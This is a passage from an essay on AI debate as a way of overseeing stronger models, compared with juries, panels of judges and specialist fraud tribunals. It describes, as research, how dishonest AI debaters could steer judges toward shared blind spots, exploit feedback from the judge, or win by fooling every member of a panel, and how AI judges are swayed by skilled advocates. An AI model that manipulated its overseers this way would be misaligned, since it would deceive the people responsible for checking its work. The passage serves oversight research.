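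Other debate experiments don't isolate the effect of questions. Rahman and colleagues found that debate improved accuracy when judges could question the debaters about COVID-19 claims, but they didn't test debate without questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people became more accurate after reading fixed debates but not after questioning a lone consultant, which suggests that having an opponent helps judges more than being able to ask questions.

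Interaction may also help by showing the debaters what the judge is thinking. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges wrote comments each round, gave a probability for each answer, and decided when to stop. The debaters were people, mostly from a university debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

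Judges made a third of their mistakes by stopping too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody had a chance to answer the reasoning behind the final decision. The scoring rule gave judges a small incentive to stop. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. For a judge who had put 80% on the right answer, another round was worthwhile only if it raised that to about 83%.

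Barristers rarely get this kind of feedback, except in occasional notes like those from the Jubilee Line jurors. With it, the finance director's side could learn that the judge had confused finished pumps with packed ones, and correct the mistake before the verdict. But a dishonest debater would also learn which arguments are working, and training could teach the debater to exploit that information.

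Later rounds of debate seem to add little for AI judges. In three pairings from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, judges reached the same verdict after the full debate as after the opening speeches alone 94% to 99% of the time. These judges did not ask questions, and a judge who did might get more from the later rounds.

Questions also give a dishonest debater a new way to influence the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a model's answers can influence which questions come next. A debater in the warehouse case could answer a question about missing customer names with an interesting detail about shipping costs, and the judge might spend the next two rounds on shipping. The paper's protocol for questioning a single model therefore accepts a claim based only on the checks it has passed. It limits the chance that a false claim passes each check,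 regardless of what was said earlier. If a claim had to pass three checks, each with at most a 10% chance of passing a false claim, a false claim would be accepted at most one time in a thousand.

A simpler rule might help judges who stop too early. Whenever a judge changes their mind, they would have to write down why and give both debaters one more reply before deciding. Researchers could test this on questions with known answers by requiring the extra round for some judges and letting others stop when they like. They would need to count both the mistakes the extra round fixed and the correct decisions it overturned.

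## Do several judges decide better than one?

Most experiments on AI debate give each transcript to one judge, while a fraud trial normally has twelve jurors. Extra judges help only if they make different mistakes, because then the others can outvote whoever is wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for large panels is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers and that each judge has the same chance $p$ of being right. It also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, so knowing that one judge is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is. For an odd number of judges $n$, the chance that the majority is right is

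$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If three judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. All three are right with probability $0.6^3=0.216$, and exactly two are right with probability $3\times0.6^2\times0.4=0.432$.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 75% | 98% |
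| 40% of the time | 35% | 25% | 2% |

The bottom row matters as much as the top one, because if most people assume that a company can't have sold pumps that are still in its own warehouse, a bigger jury is more likely than a smaller one to get the accounting wrong.

### Why twelve votes may be worth three

Judges who read the same debate are unlikely to make independent errors. In the story experiments, Khan and colleagues traced most wrong verdicts after debates to weak arguments by the honest debater, which would make the right verdict harder to reach for anyone who read that transcript.

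Other mistakes are specific to one judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 24 debates that an AI judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw. A second judge might well have caught that error. In 6 of the 12 debates about general knowledge, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its own answer, which could mislead a whole panel.

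A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. Let $\phi$ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. If each vote has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $k$ votes has variance $\sigma^2(1+(k-1)\phi)/k$. The average of $n$ independent votes has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

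$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

Twelve jurors whose votes have an average correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to $12/(1+11\times0.3)$, or about 2.8, independent votes. At that correlation, adding jurors cannot raise the number above $1/0.3$, or about 3.3. The formula measures how noisy the average vote is, so it gives only a rough idea of how often the majority is right.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven families. The models answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached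 about 94%.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

The answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, so some of the models' shared errors may be disagreements with people rather than mistakes. However, Kohli found about the same number of effective votes when the models instead chose the better of two responses. The corresponding figures for human annotators were 4.0 to 5.8, although their own votes had helped make the answer key.

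*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) also found little benefit from extra AI judges. Small models marked solutions to maths, science and general reasoning questions, and the best jury of three beat the best single model by 0.06 percentage points. These models had a reference answer to mark against, which the judge of a debate would not have.

AI judges that often disagree can still share their worst mistakes. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an AI jury was unanimous in 38.3% of its decisions about 60 debates. The researchers had no correct answers to check these decisions against, so they treated the disagreement as a sign of unreliability and did not base their main findings on the jury.

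### What jurors gain from talking

Jurors discuss a case before they decide it, and the Jubilee Line jurors said such discussions had improved their understanding. In *Are Twelve Heads Better than One?*, Ellsworth (1989) recorded 18 mock juries to see what kinds of mistakes discussion corrects. Each jury watched a two-and-a-half-hour re-enactment of a murder trial, then deliberated for an hour.

By the end of the hour, the juries had corrected all their errors about important facts. Jurors then correctly answered an average of 8.8 out of 14 multiple-choice questions about the facts, compared with 3.5 expected from guessing. They did better than people who had watched the trial without discussing it.

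Discussion did not improve the jurors' understanding of the law. On average they answered 11.7 out of 18 true-or-false questions correctly, no better than people who had not deliberated, and Ellsworth considered this no better than guessing. When a jury changed its position on a point of law, it went from wrong to right 52% of the time and from right to wrong 48% of the time. On two juries, people who had voted to acquit switched to manslaughter because others persuaded them that self-defence was the same as "involuntary manslaughter", a category the judge had told them was not relevant to the case.

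Jurors can often settle an argument about what a witness said because several of them remember it. When discussing the law, Ellsworth's jurors relied heavily on phrases they had known before the trial, such as "heat of passion", and tended to believe whoever sounded confident. They probably also shared many misconceptions, in which case nobody could correct them. With written directions, they could have checked the law, as the Arizona juries could.

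Pritchard and Keenan (2002) also found that deliberation corrected errors of memory without adding new ones, but the overall improvement was slight.

Discussion can also leave a jury with fewer independent opinions than it started with. Ellsworth had to discard one jury because an amateur actor who had recently starred in *12 Angry Men* dominated it with arguments from the play. The other juries often chose a man who said he had experience to lead them. Women made up 65% of the jurors, but 16 of the 18 leaders were men. The leaders were only slightly more likely than the other jurors to have served on a jury before (39% compared with 36%).

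Ellsworth's case was a simple killing, with only about two hours of testimony. Discussion might help more in a long fraud trial, where nobody remembers everything. A review from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, concluded that large, varied groups should do better than individuals at deciding facts in complex cases. Such groups remember more between them, check one another's errors, and are more likely to include someone very able.

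That conclusion is based on how groups perform at similar tasks, and there is little direct evidence from complex trials. Participants in the simulation of the Maxwell fraud trial gave individual verdicts, so it can't show what a group would have added. Sanders (1993), in *Jury Deliberation in a Complex Case*, studied a jury in a lawsuit against a drug company and noted that there were few useful reports of real deliberations in complex civil cases.

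### Steering towards a shared blind spot

Condorcet's theorem treats judges' errors as random, but debaters can try to cause them. In a 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argued that debaters can steer a debate towards subjects on which the judge makes systematic errors. This is easier in protocols that break a question into smaller ones, because the debaters influence which small question the judge finally answers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compared this to finding a "bug" in the human judge.

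Voudouris proposes "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge each debate, as a partial remedy. Suppose a debater could steer towards certain questions, and each judge would get 5% of them wrong. If eleven judges make their errors independently, the majority would be wrong on only about six questions in a million. But if all eleven get the same questions wrong, the jury does no better than a single judge.

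A shared bias can make a jury less accurate than a single judge. Suppose people are right 80% of the time on half of all questions and 40% of the time on the other half, where a common intuition misleads them. A single judge is then right 60% of the time overall. A jury of eleven, deciding by majority vote, is right 99% of the time on the easier half and 25% on the harder half, or 62% overall. Condorcet's theorem would give 75% if each juror had an independent 60% chance of being right on every question. If a dishonest debater steers every debate towards the harder half, the jury is right 25% of the time, while a single judge would be right 40% of the time.

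Jurors share biases of this kind. Hans describes an experiment by Mark Alicke in which people read about a speeding driver who caused an accident. They blamed him more if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents. In the warehouse debate, the quotation from the pensioner who lost her savings might sway most of a panel in the same way.

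### Arguments that survive human error

Geoffrey Irving, first author of the original debate proposal, suggested another defence in a 2025 post for UK AISI. While a jury is meant to reduce the number of errors, his protocol is designed on the assumption that some will remain, and it requires arguments to hold up despite them.

Suppose people answer at most a small share $\epsilon$ of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may overrule the human judge's answers to up to a share $\epsilon$ of the questions, and he chooses which ones. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only if her argument would still succeed whichever answers were wrong, up to that share.

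In the warehouse debate, suppose $\epsilon$ is 1% and the questions are whether each of the 400 pumps was ready to ship. Bob can overrule four answers, so Alice can't establish that all 400 were ready, even if they were. But she can establish that at least 390 were.

Bob can't list his choices in advance because there are too many possible questions. Instead, the protocol saves a copy of Bob before the debate starts and asks it, one question at a time, whether to overrule the human. The copy forgets each question before it sees the next. An overseer can test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't overrule the human too often.

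The difficulty is deciding what counts as the total. If it is every question that people normally answer, the 400 about pumps are a negligible share, and Bob could overrule all of them. A commenter on the post raised a similar objection using questions about whether computer programs ever stop running. If the total includes only questions that come up in debates, Bob has less freedom, but the assumption that people get 99% of them right becomes harder to defend, because trained debaters may have steered towards strange questions that people get wrong.

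Another commenter asked how anyone could measure $\epsilon$ when the correct answers are unknown. One suggestion in reply was to compare ordinary judges with larger, more expert teams given more time. Irving and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2018 that a majority vote could help detect unreliable judges. Neither method detects an error that the larger group shares. The other suggestion was to raise $\epsilon$ until the debates stop being useful and then lower it slightly, which sets the safety margin by what developers can tolerate.

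### Panels judging AI debates

Voudouris argued for juries more fully in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a 2026 paper with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. Carro and colleagues then tested the argument with panels of people and panels of AI models.

The researchers first formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and combined their answers afterwards. A majority vote would have been right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to more confident judges' votes produced 45.8% accuracy before the debate and 65.3% after it, the best result of any method they tried with people.

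Most of this gain came from the debates. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, about 59% of individuals were right after reading a debate, so voting added roughly 4 points and confidence weighting another 3. The 3 points from confidence weighting amount to two more correct verdicts among 72 groups. Voting helped about as much as Condorcet's theorem predicts, since the majority of three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time would be right about 63% of the time.

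Carro and colleagues also had some panels discuss the debate before answering again. Human panels talked in an online chat for 3 to 10 minutes. The AI judges were again told to hold a broad belief that was either right or wrong. Half of the AI panels had a majority with the wrong belief, so accuracy close to 50% is partly due to the design.

| Panel | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
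|---|---|---|
| Two to four people | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person with two AI models | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Three copies of one AI model, required to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies of one AI model | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven AI judges drawn from five models | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Only the loss for the three copies and the gain for the varied panel of seven were statistically significant. Among the 127 people who talked to one another, six switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it.

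The copies of one model tended to give in to the majority. In panels of three that did not have to agree, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of the minority gave in. A lone judge with the right answer also gave in more often than a lone judge with the wrong one.

In the varied panels of seven, the pattern reversed. Minority judges abandoned a wrong answer 28% of the time and a right one 11% of the time, which suggests that the better arguments were winning. But a vote without discussion might have done as well. The table shows the accuracy of individual judges, and their average can rise simply because they copy a majority that is usually right. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in varied panels. They also gave the judges in these panels different personal backgrounds, so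 the benefit may not come from using different models.

Increasing the panel from three AI judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy under any method. Laddha and colleagues found that discussion between small AI judges lowered accuracy in every set-up they tried.

### When to vote and when to talk

Discussion helped Ellsworth's jurors correct factual errors but didn't help the people who judged AI debates. This is probably because the jurors had watched a long trial without taking notes, so each remembered different parts of it. The people judging AI debates had all just read the same 600 words, so they had little to tell each other. Discussion could be more useful in a dispute with thousands of documents, especially if each judge had examined different ones. Researchers could test this by dividing a long transcript among the members of some panels and giving every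 member of other panels the whole transcript.

According to *A Jury of One*, mock jurors in the minority win over the majority more easily when they favour acquittal than when they favour conviction. The burden of proof probably helps those who favour acquittal, since they only have to persuade the others to doubt. In a debate with two answers and no default, a lone dissenting judge has no such advantage.

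Whatever the panel, it makes sense to record each judge's answer and confidence privately before any discussion. Ellsworth found that juries that put off voting brought out more facts than juries that voted at once, but all of her jurors had given a private verdict on a questionnaire before they met. Early votes are probably a problem because people feel obliged to defend a position they have announced, so a private vote should do no harm. Confidence is also most useful before discussion. Among the people in Carro and colleagues' discussions who began with the wrong broad belief, average confidence rose from 63 to 68 as they talked, while accuracy stayed at 48%.

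Choosing judges from different AI companies adds some variety, but Kohli's seven model families still made many of the same mistakes. Varying what the judges see could help more. In *Quantilized Debate and Consultancy in Image Environments*, combining one AI judge's verdicts on different random parts of an image worked almost as well as debate. For the warehouse case, a developer could run several debates and give each judge a different one. If the honest debater then chose a poor quotation in one debate, it would affect only one judge.

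English juries must try to reach a unanimous verdict, though the trial judge can eventually accept a majority of ten out of twelve. In an AI debate, agreement reached through discussion is poor evidence that the panel is right, because the minority may have given in. Dewan goes further in *When Consensus Acquits*, arguing that unanimity can itself be a reason for suspicion if someone may have pressured the court into agreeing.

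Agreement between judges who haven't spoken to one another is more informative. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the questions on which it was unanimous, compared with 72.0% of all questions. A developer could therefore use only unanimous verdicts as training rewards. But Kohli's judges were unanimously wrong on 29 questions, and a developer should worry about these errors most, because a dishonest debater would be rewarded only for fooling every judge, and training would favour arguments that do so.

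## Would a specialist tribunal do better than lay jurors?

A bigger panel doesn't help if none of its members can follow the accounting, so the obvious alternative is to choose members who can. In 1986 the Roskill Committee proposed that a judge and two people with relevant business expertise, instead of a jury, should try the most complex frauds in England and Wales. Governments have returned to the idea several times since, and in 2026 Parliament was debating a version without the business experts.

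### Forty years of proposals

Most of the committee thought complex frauds were too difficult for many jurors. One member, Walter Merricks, dissented because he did not think the evidence justified removing the jury. The committee's listening experiment could not settle the disagreement because the listeners heard only a short extract from a trial, and Parliament kept the jury.

Auld's 2001 review of the criminal courts proposed a similar tribunal. In serious and complex frauds, the trial judge could choose to sit with lay members from a specialist panel, and a defendant could ask for a judge alone. Auld also considered bringing back special juries, whose members would need experience of business and finance. UK Parliament's *Fraud (Trials Without a Jury) Bill*, the record of a 2006 committee debate, quotes his objections that courts had hardly used special juries for decades before Parliament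 abolished them for criminal cases in 1949, and that someone would have to decide which qualifications counted.

By then ministers preferred trial by a judge alone, partly because suitable tribunal members might be hard to find and expensive to pay. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 already contained a power to hold fraud trials without a jury if their length or complexity would make them too burdensome for jurors. But the power could not take effect until both Houses of Parliament voted again to approve it, and they never did. The 2006 bill would have removed that requirement, but the House of Lords blocked it. Parliament repealed the power in 2012.

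Sir Brian Leveson's review revived the idea in 2025, again with a judge sitting alone, which is a different reform from Roskill's. A Crown Court judge is an expert in law and may have learned a good deal of accounting from earlier fraud trials, but isn't an accountant. In the warehouse case, a judge alone would depend on the two expert witnesses much as the jurors do.

The government's Courts and Tribunals Bill went further than Leveson, and would also have let judges sit alone in cases with a likely sentence of three years or less. Ministers dropped that plan on 4 October 2026, but the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) says judges will still be able to try "technical and lengthy" fraud and financial offences alone. The bill then passed the Commons. Briefings from JUSTICE, a law reform charity, show that it reached the Lords later that month and was in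 committee there on 16 November, so it was not yet law.

TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 4* (2026), the record of a Commons committee debate in April, describes how the fraud clause would let a judge order a trial without a jury. At least one charge must be on a list that includes false accounting, insider dealing and conspiracy to defraud. The judge must also decide that the case is complex or lengthy enough and that a trial without a jury is in the public interest, and give reasons. The defendant can't appeal against the decision before the trial.

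The clause did not define "complex" or "lengthy". Two academics, Natalie Hodgson and Matt Thomason, contrasted it with New Zealand law, under which a court must first take all reasonable steps to shorten the trial and can dispense with the jury only if the trial still seems likely to last more than 20 sitting days. Under that rule, the Jubilee Line prosecutors would have had to narrow their second charge before anyone considered removing the jury.

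### Burden or competence?

Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, told the committee that the government's main concern was the burden on jurors, and that it was not claiming they couldn't follow complex fraud trials. Almost 3,000 jurors sat in trials of more than six weeks in 2024 and 2025, and long trials are especially hard on people who are self-employed or have caring responsibilities. The October announcement also gave the burden on jurors as a reason.

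Others still doubt that jurors can cope. In a Lords debate in July 2025, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Trial by Jury*, a speaker traced Leveson's proposal back to Roskill and said that complex fraud trials were often very difficult for juries. If the problem is instead the burden on jurors, research on comprehension hardly matters, and shorter court days might help. A Liberal Democrat MP asked about sitting from 8 am until midday, which would free jurors' afternoons, but Sackman did not know whether her department had modelled it.

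The government also expects to save time. Sackman said trials in New South Wales became 29% shorter when the state introduced judge-only trials in complex cases. However, judges there can order such a trial when the defendant asks for one, and defendants who ask may have simpler disputes than others. In *Complex Fraud Trials without Juries?*, Herd and Vickers (2026) say the government has no evidence for its claim that the change could shorten trials. In *Will removing juries speed up fraud trials?*, Belton (2026) thinks the key question is whether removing juries would reduce delays, not whether a judge understands financial evidence better.

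The Bar Council's *Legislative scrutiny*, the barristers' evidence to MPs, argues that writing the judgment could cancel any saving from trying cases without a jury. A judge can hear other cases while a jury deliberates, but a judge sitting alone has to weigh the evidence and explain the verdict. The Bar Council adds that Leveson wanted clear definitions and suggested a pilot. JUSTICE also strongly opposes restricting jury trials.

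The Bar Council's other main objection is that most fraud cases depend on whether the defendant was dishonest by the standards of ordinary people, and a jury represents those standards better than one judge can. New South Wales partly recognises this, since its courts can refuse a judge-only trial if it would involve applying "objective community standards". In the warehouse case, an accountant might be better than a juror at deciding whether the sales met the accounting rule, but not necessarily at judging what ordinary people would call dishonest.

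Yasmin Qureshi, a Labour MP who used to prosecute complex cases, told the committee that lawyers have to present a case to a judge in the same way as to a jury, and that a judge will be just as confused if they do it badly. If she is right, judges and juries shouldn't disagree more often as cases get harder.

### How often judges and juries agree

Researchers have tested this by asking trial judges what verdict they would have given. *The American Jury* (1966), by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, reports on 3,576 American criminal trials, using questionnaires that 555 judges filled in. Its table counts each hung jury as half an acquittal and half a conviction.

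| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 14% | 3% |
| Judge would have convicted | 19% | 64% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the trials. When they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. Kalven and Zeisel also asked the judges how difficult the evidence was to follow, and found that disagreement was no more common in difficult cases than in easy ones.

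Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues repeated part of this work in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), with more than 300 trials from four American cities. They found almost the same rate of agreement, and little sign that complex evidence or law explained the disagreements. Their data suggested instead that judges need less evidence to convict than juries do.

In *Trial Complexity* (1994), Heuer and Penrod, who ran the courtroom experiments on notes and questions, used their sample of 160 trials to assess separately how difficult the evidence was, how difficult the law was and how much information there was. Judges agreed with juries in 74% of the criminal trials and 63% of the civil ones. Agreement did not fall as the trials became more complex.

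These results count against the idea that jurors get lost in hard cases that judges can follow. They are weaker evidence about the largest frauds, because few of the trials were nearly as long as the Maxwell or Jubilee Line cases. The judges were also reporting what they would have done, without having to write a judgment or send anyone to prison.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Some agreement is inevitable when judges and juries both usually convict. In Kalven and Zeisel's table, the judges would have convicted in 83% of trials and the juries convicted in 67%. If each had reached verdicts at those rates without looking at the evidence, they would still have agreed 61% of the time, since $0.83\times0.67+0.17\times0.33\approx0.61$.

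The table does set an upper limit on the average accuracy of judge and jury. If each case has one correct verdict, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. They disagreed in 22% of trials, so their error rates must add up to at least 22%, and their average accuracy can be at most 89%. But the table doesn't set a lower limit, because the trials counted as agreement include any in which both were wrong, for example because a forged stock record fooled the judge and all twelve jurors.

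If judges and jurors agree as often in complex cases as in simple ones, it could mean that both coped with the harder cases, or that the harder cases misled them in the same way. Validating an AI judge by how often it agrees with human experts, rather than on questions with known answers, has the same weakness.

Judges and juries also differ in how readily they convict. Suppose a trial judge and a jury both think there is an 85% chance that a finance director is guilty of fraud. The judge might convict and the jury might not, although both understood the evidence. Replacing juries with judges could therefore produce more convictions even if judges are no better at following the evidence. Similarly, in AI debates where the judge can reject a solution, two equally able judges could give different verdicts because one needs more convincing. Recording each judge's confidence as well as the verdict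 would help to separate differences in caution from differences in understanding.

A judge sitting alone also sees evidence that would be kept from a jury. As Qureshi pointed out, a trial judge can send the jury out while lawyers argue about whether to admit evidence. Without a jury, the judge who excludes the evidence then has to disregard it. Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, gave American judges hypothetical cases and found that several kinds of inadmissible information still influenced their decisions. O'Keefe's suggestion of a mediator who removes misleading arguments from an AI debate would therefore work best if the mediator and the judge were different people or models.

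### Autonomy: a judge and a jury on the same company

Hewlett-Packard, the American computer company, bought the British software firm Autonomy in 2011 for about $11bn. It later accused Autonomy's founder, Mike Lynch, and its finance chief, Sushovan Hussain, of inflating the company's revenue. Some of the accusations resembled the warehouse case. For instance, Hewlett-Packard said Autonomy had booked sales to resellers before any real customer had bought the software.

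In 2022 an English judge, Mr Justice Hildyard, ruled in a civil case that both men had committed fraud. In 2024 a jury in San Francisco acquitted Lynch of every criminal charge. These outcomes alone don't show whether the jurors failed to follow the accounting or recognised weaknesses in the case that the judge had missed.

Neither conclusion follows. Hildyard had to decide whether fraud was more likely than not, while the jurors had to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt. Someone who heard all the evidence and thought there was an 80% chance of fraud should have found against Lynch in London and acquitted him in San Francisco. The evidence and the rules about what the court could hear also differed. In 2018, another San Francisco jury had convicted Hussain over the same company's accounts, so lay jurors were evidently able to find fraud in them.

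The clearest difference is that Hildyard explained his decision, while the jurors gave only their verdicts. His judgment runs to more than 1,600 pages, and a reader can look up why he rejected a given explanation of a particular sale. But the London trial ended in January 2020, and he did not announce his main conclusions until two years later, which supports the Bar Council's point that writing reasons takes time.

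### Hayes: when the professional makes the mistake

Tom Hayes was a trader accused of conspiring to rig LIBOR, the benchmark in the trials where Rowe gave evidence. He had asked the people who submitted banks' estimates to give figures that suited his trades. A central question was whether an estimate could still be honest if the submitter chose it from a range of reasonable figures because it helped the bank.

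The trial judge decided that question himself, directing the jurors that, as a matter of law, a submission influenced by trading interests was not a genuine estimate. They convicted Hayes in 2015. In *R v Hayes* (2025), the UK Supreme Court ruled that the jury should have decided whether his submissions were genuine, because that was a question of fact. The court quashed his conviction and that of Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader whose case concerned Euribor, the equivalent benchmark for the euro. It also said that a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes on the evidence.

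Nothing in the ruling suggests that the jurors misunderstood the finance. The trial judge made the mistake, and the Court of Appeal upheld it. If he had tried Hayes without a jury, he would probably have made the same mistake and decided the facts on that basis. A written judgment would have recorded the error, but the jury directions were already on record, and correcting them still took ten years.

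The instructions that a developer gives the judge could cause a similar problem in an AI debate. Suppose the instructions in the warehouse debate say that a sale doesn't count if the company wanted it to meet a forecast. The accounting rule contains no such condition, so a company that met the rule could still lose. An expert who followed the instructions would get this wrong as reliably as a lay judge, and training would reward debaters for dwelling on the forecast. A larger panel would not help, since every member would have the same instructions. Developers should therefore have someone check the instructions separately from the judge's competence, for example by running the same debates with independently written instructions and examining every case where the verdict changes.

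### AI judges and skilled advocates

For most AI debates, the likeliest alternative to a person is a weaker AI model, which is cheap and can judge thousands of debates a day. In 2026, Oisín Suttle and David Lillis, two academics in Ireland, tested how much such judges depend on who is arguing. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes how they did it:

1. They took real appeals from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States in which at least one judge had dissented.
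2. They extracted the facts and the legal issues.
3. They had four AI models, chosen to range from strong to weak advocates, write the best arguments they could for each side.
4. They gave these arguments to other AI models acting as judges, varying which advocate argued for which side.

*Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the quality of the argument "significantly influenced" leading AI models acting as judges. If they decided only on the merits, it should make little difference which model argued a side. Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, that judges should decide on the law and the facts "rather than being swayed by a skilled advocate".

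Suppose an AI judge sides with the appellant in 70% of cases when the stronger advocate argues for the appellant, and in 50% of the same cases when the advocates swap sides. Comparing the two results would show that the judge changed its decision in at least a fifth of the cases, even though the facts and the law were the same.

Changing the decision isn't always a mistake. A good advocate may notice a sound argument that a weak one missed, and a good judge would take it into account. Suttle and Lillis used split decisions, in which experienced judges had disagreed with each other, so there was no agreed answer to show which changes were improvements. Argument should also matter most in these cases, and an AI judge might be much steadier when the answer is obvious. The result also doesn't show that AI judges are more easily swayed than people. Testing that would require giving human judges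 the same pairs of arguments.

In the story experiments, Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive together, and AI judges became more accurate. Suttle and Lillis deliberately created mismatches, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Training a model against a copy of itself avoids the most obvious mismatch, but the contest may still be uneven if one side has the harder case to explain.

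AI judges can be too easily led by the advocates when they have no firm opinion of their own, and too stubborn when they do. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that rate how persuasive an argument is. Ratings inflated by the judge's prior beliefs accounted for 88% of the failures they analysed, and further tests found the same weakness in models judging debates.

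AI judges can still be useful despite these weaknesses. In *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026) had AI models debate contract questions with known answers. In all three set-ups where the same model played every part, adding an AI judge made the results more accurate than relying on the advocates alone.

A developer could combine the two designs by swapping strong and weak advocates on questions with known answers. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time when the stronger advocate defends the truth and 60% when the weaker one does. The 75% average would hide how much less accurate the judge is when the honest debater is the weaker one. Running the same test on lay people and experts would show whether either group's accuracy depends less on which side has the stronger advocate, at least for advocates like those tested.

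### Choosing a judge for the warehouse debate

An accountant judging the warehouse debate could notice a mistake that neither debater mentioned, and would be harder to fool about what the rule requires. But an expert may also rely on outside knowledge that the debaters never hear about. If the accountant wrongly believes that pump customers never ask for storage, and doesn't mention it, the honest debater can't correct the mistake. The accountants on Roskill's tribunal could also have relied on untested beliefs in their private discussions. The protocol could reduce this risk by requiring the judge to state any outside fact that affects the decision and letting both debaters reply before the verdict.

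Expert time is also scarce. If each debate takes half an hour to judge, 10,000 debates need 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of one accountant's full-time work. A developer is likely to use an AI judge for most debates and have experts judge a sample, including some where swapping the advocates changed the AI judge's verdict. The sample should also include debates where the verdict stayed the same, because an AI judge that is wrong about the subject may reach the same wrong verdict both times.

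Experts are most useful when they can check the answer themselves. When a task is too hard for that, they are in much the same position as jurors, though they understand the terms better. Someone who has audited pump makers for twenty years might still be unable to follow an AI system's argument about a million linked transactions.

The choice also depends on what the debate is about. An accountant, or an AI judge that accountants have tested, should decide whether the company met the accounting rule. But a panel of lay people could be the better judge of whether the accounts would have misled an ordinary investor, since that depends partly on what ordinary investors know. An accountant who has known for years what "bill-and-hold" means may find it hard to imagine reading the accounts without that knowledge.
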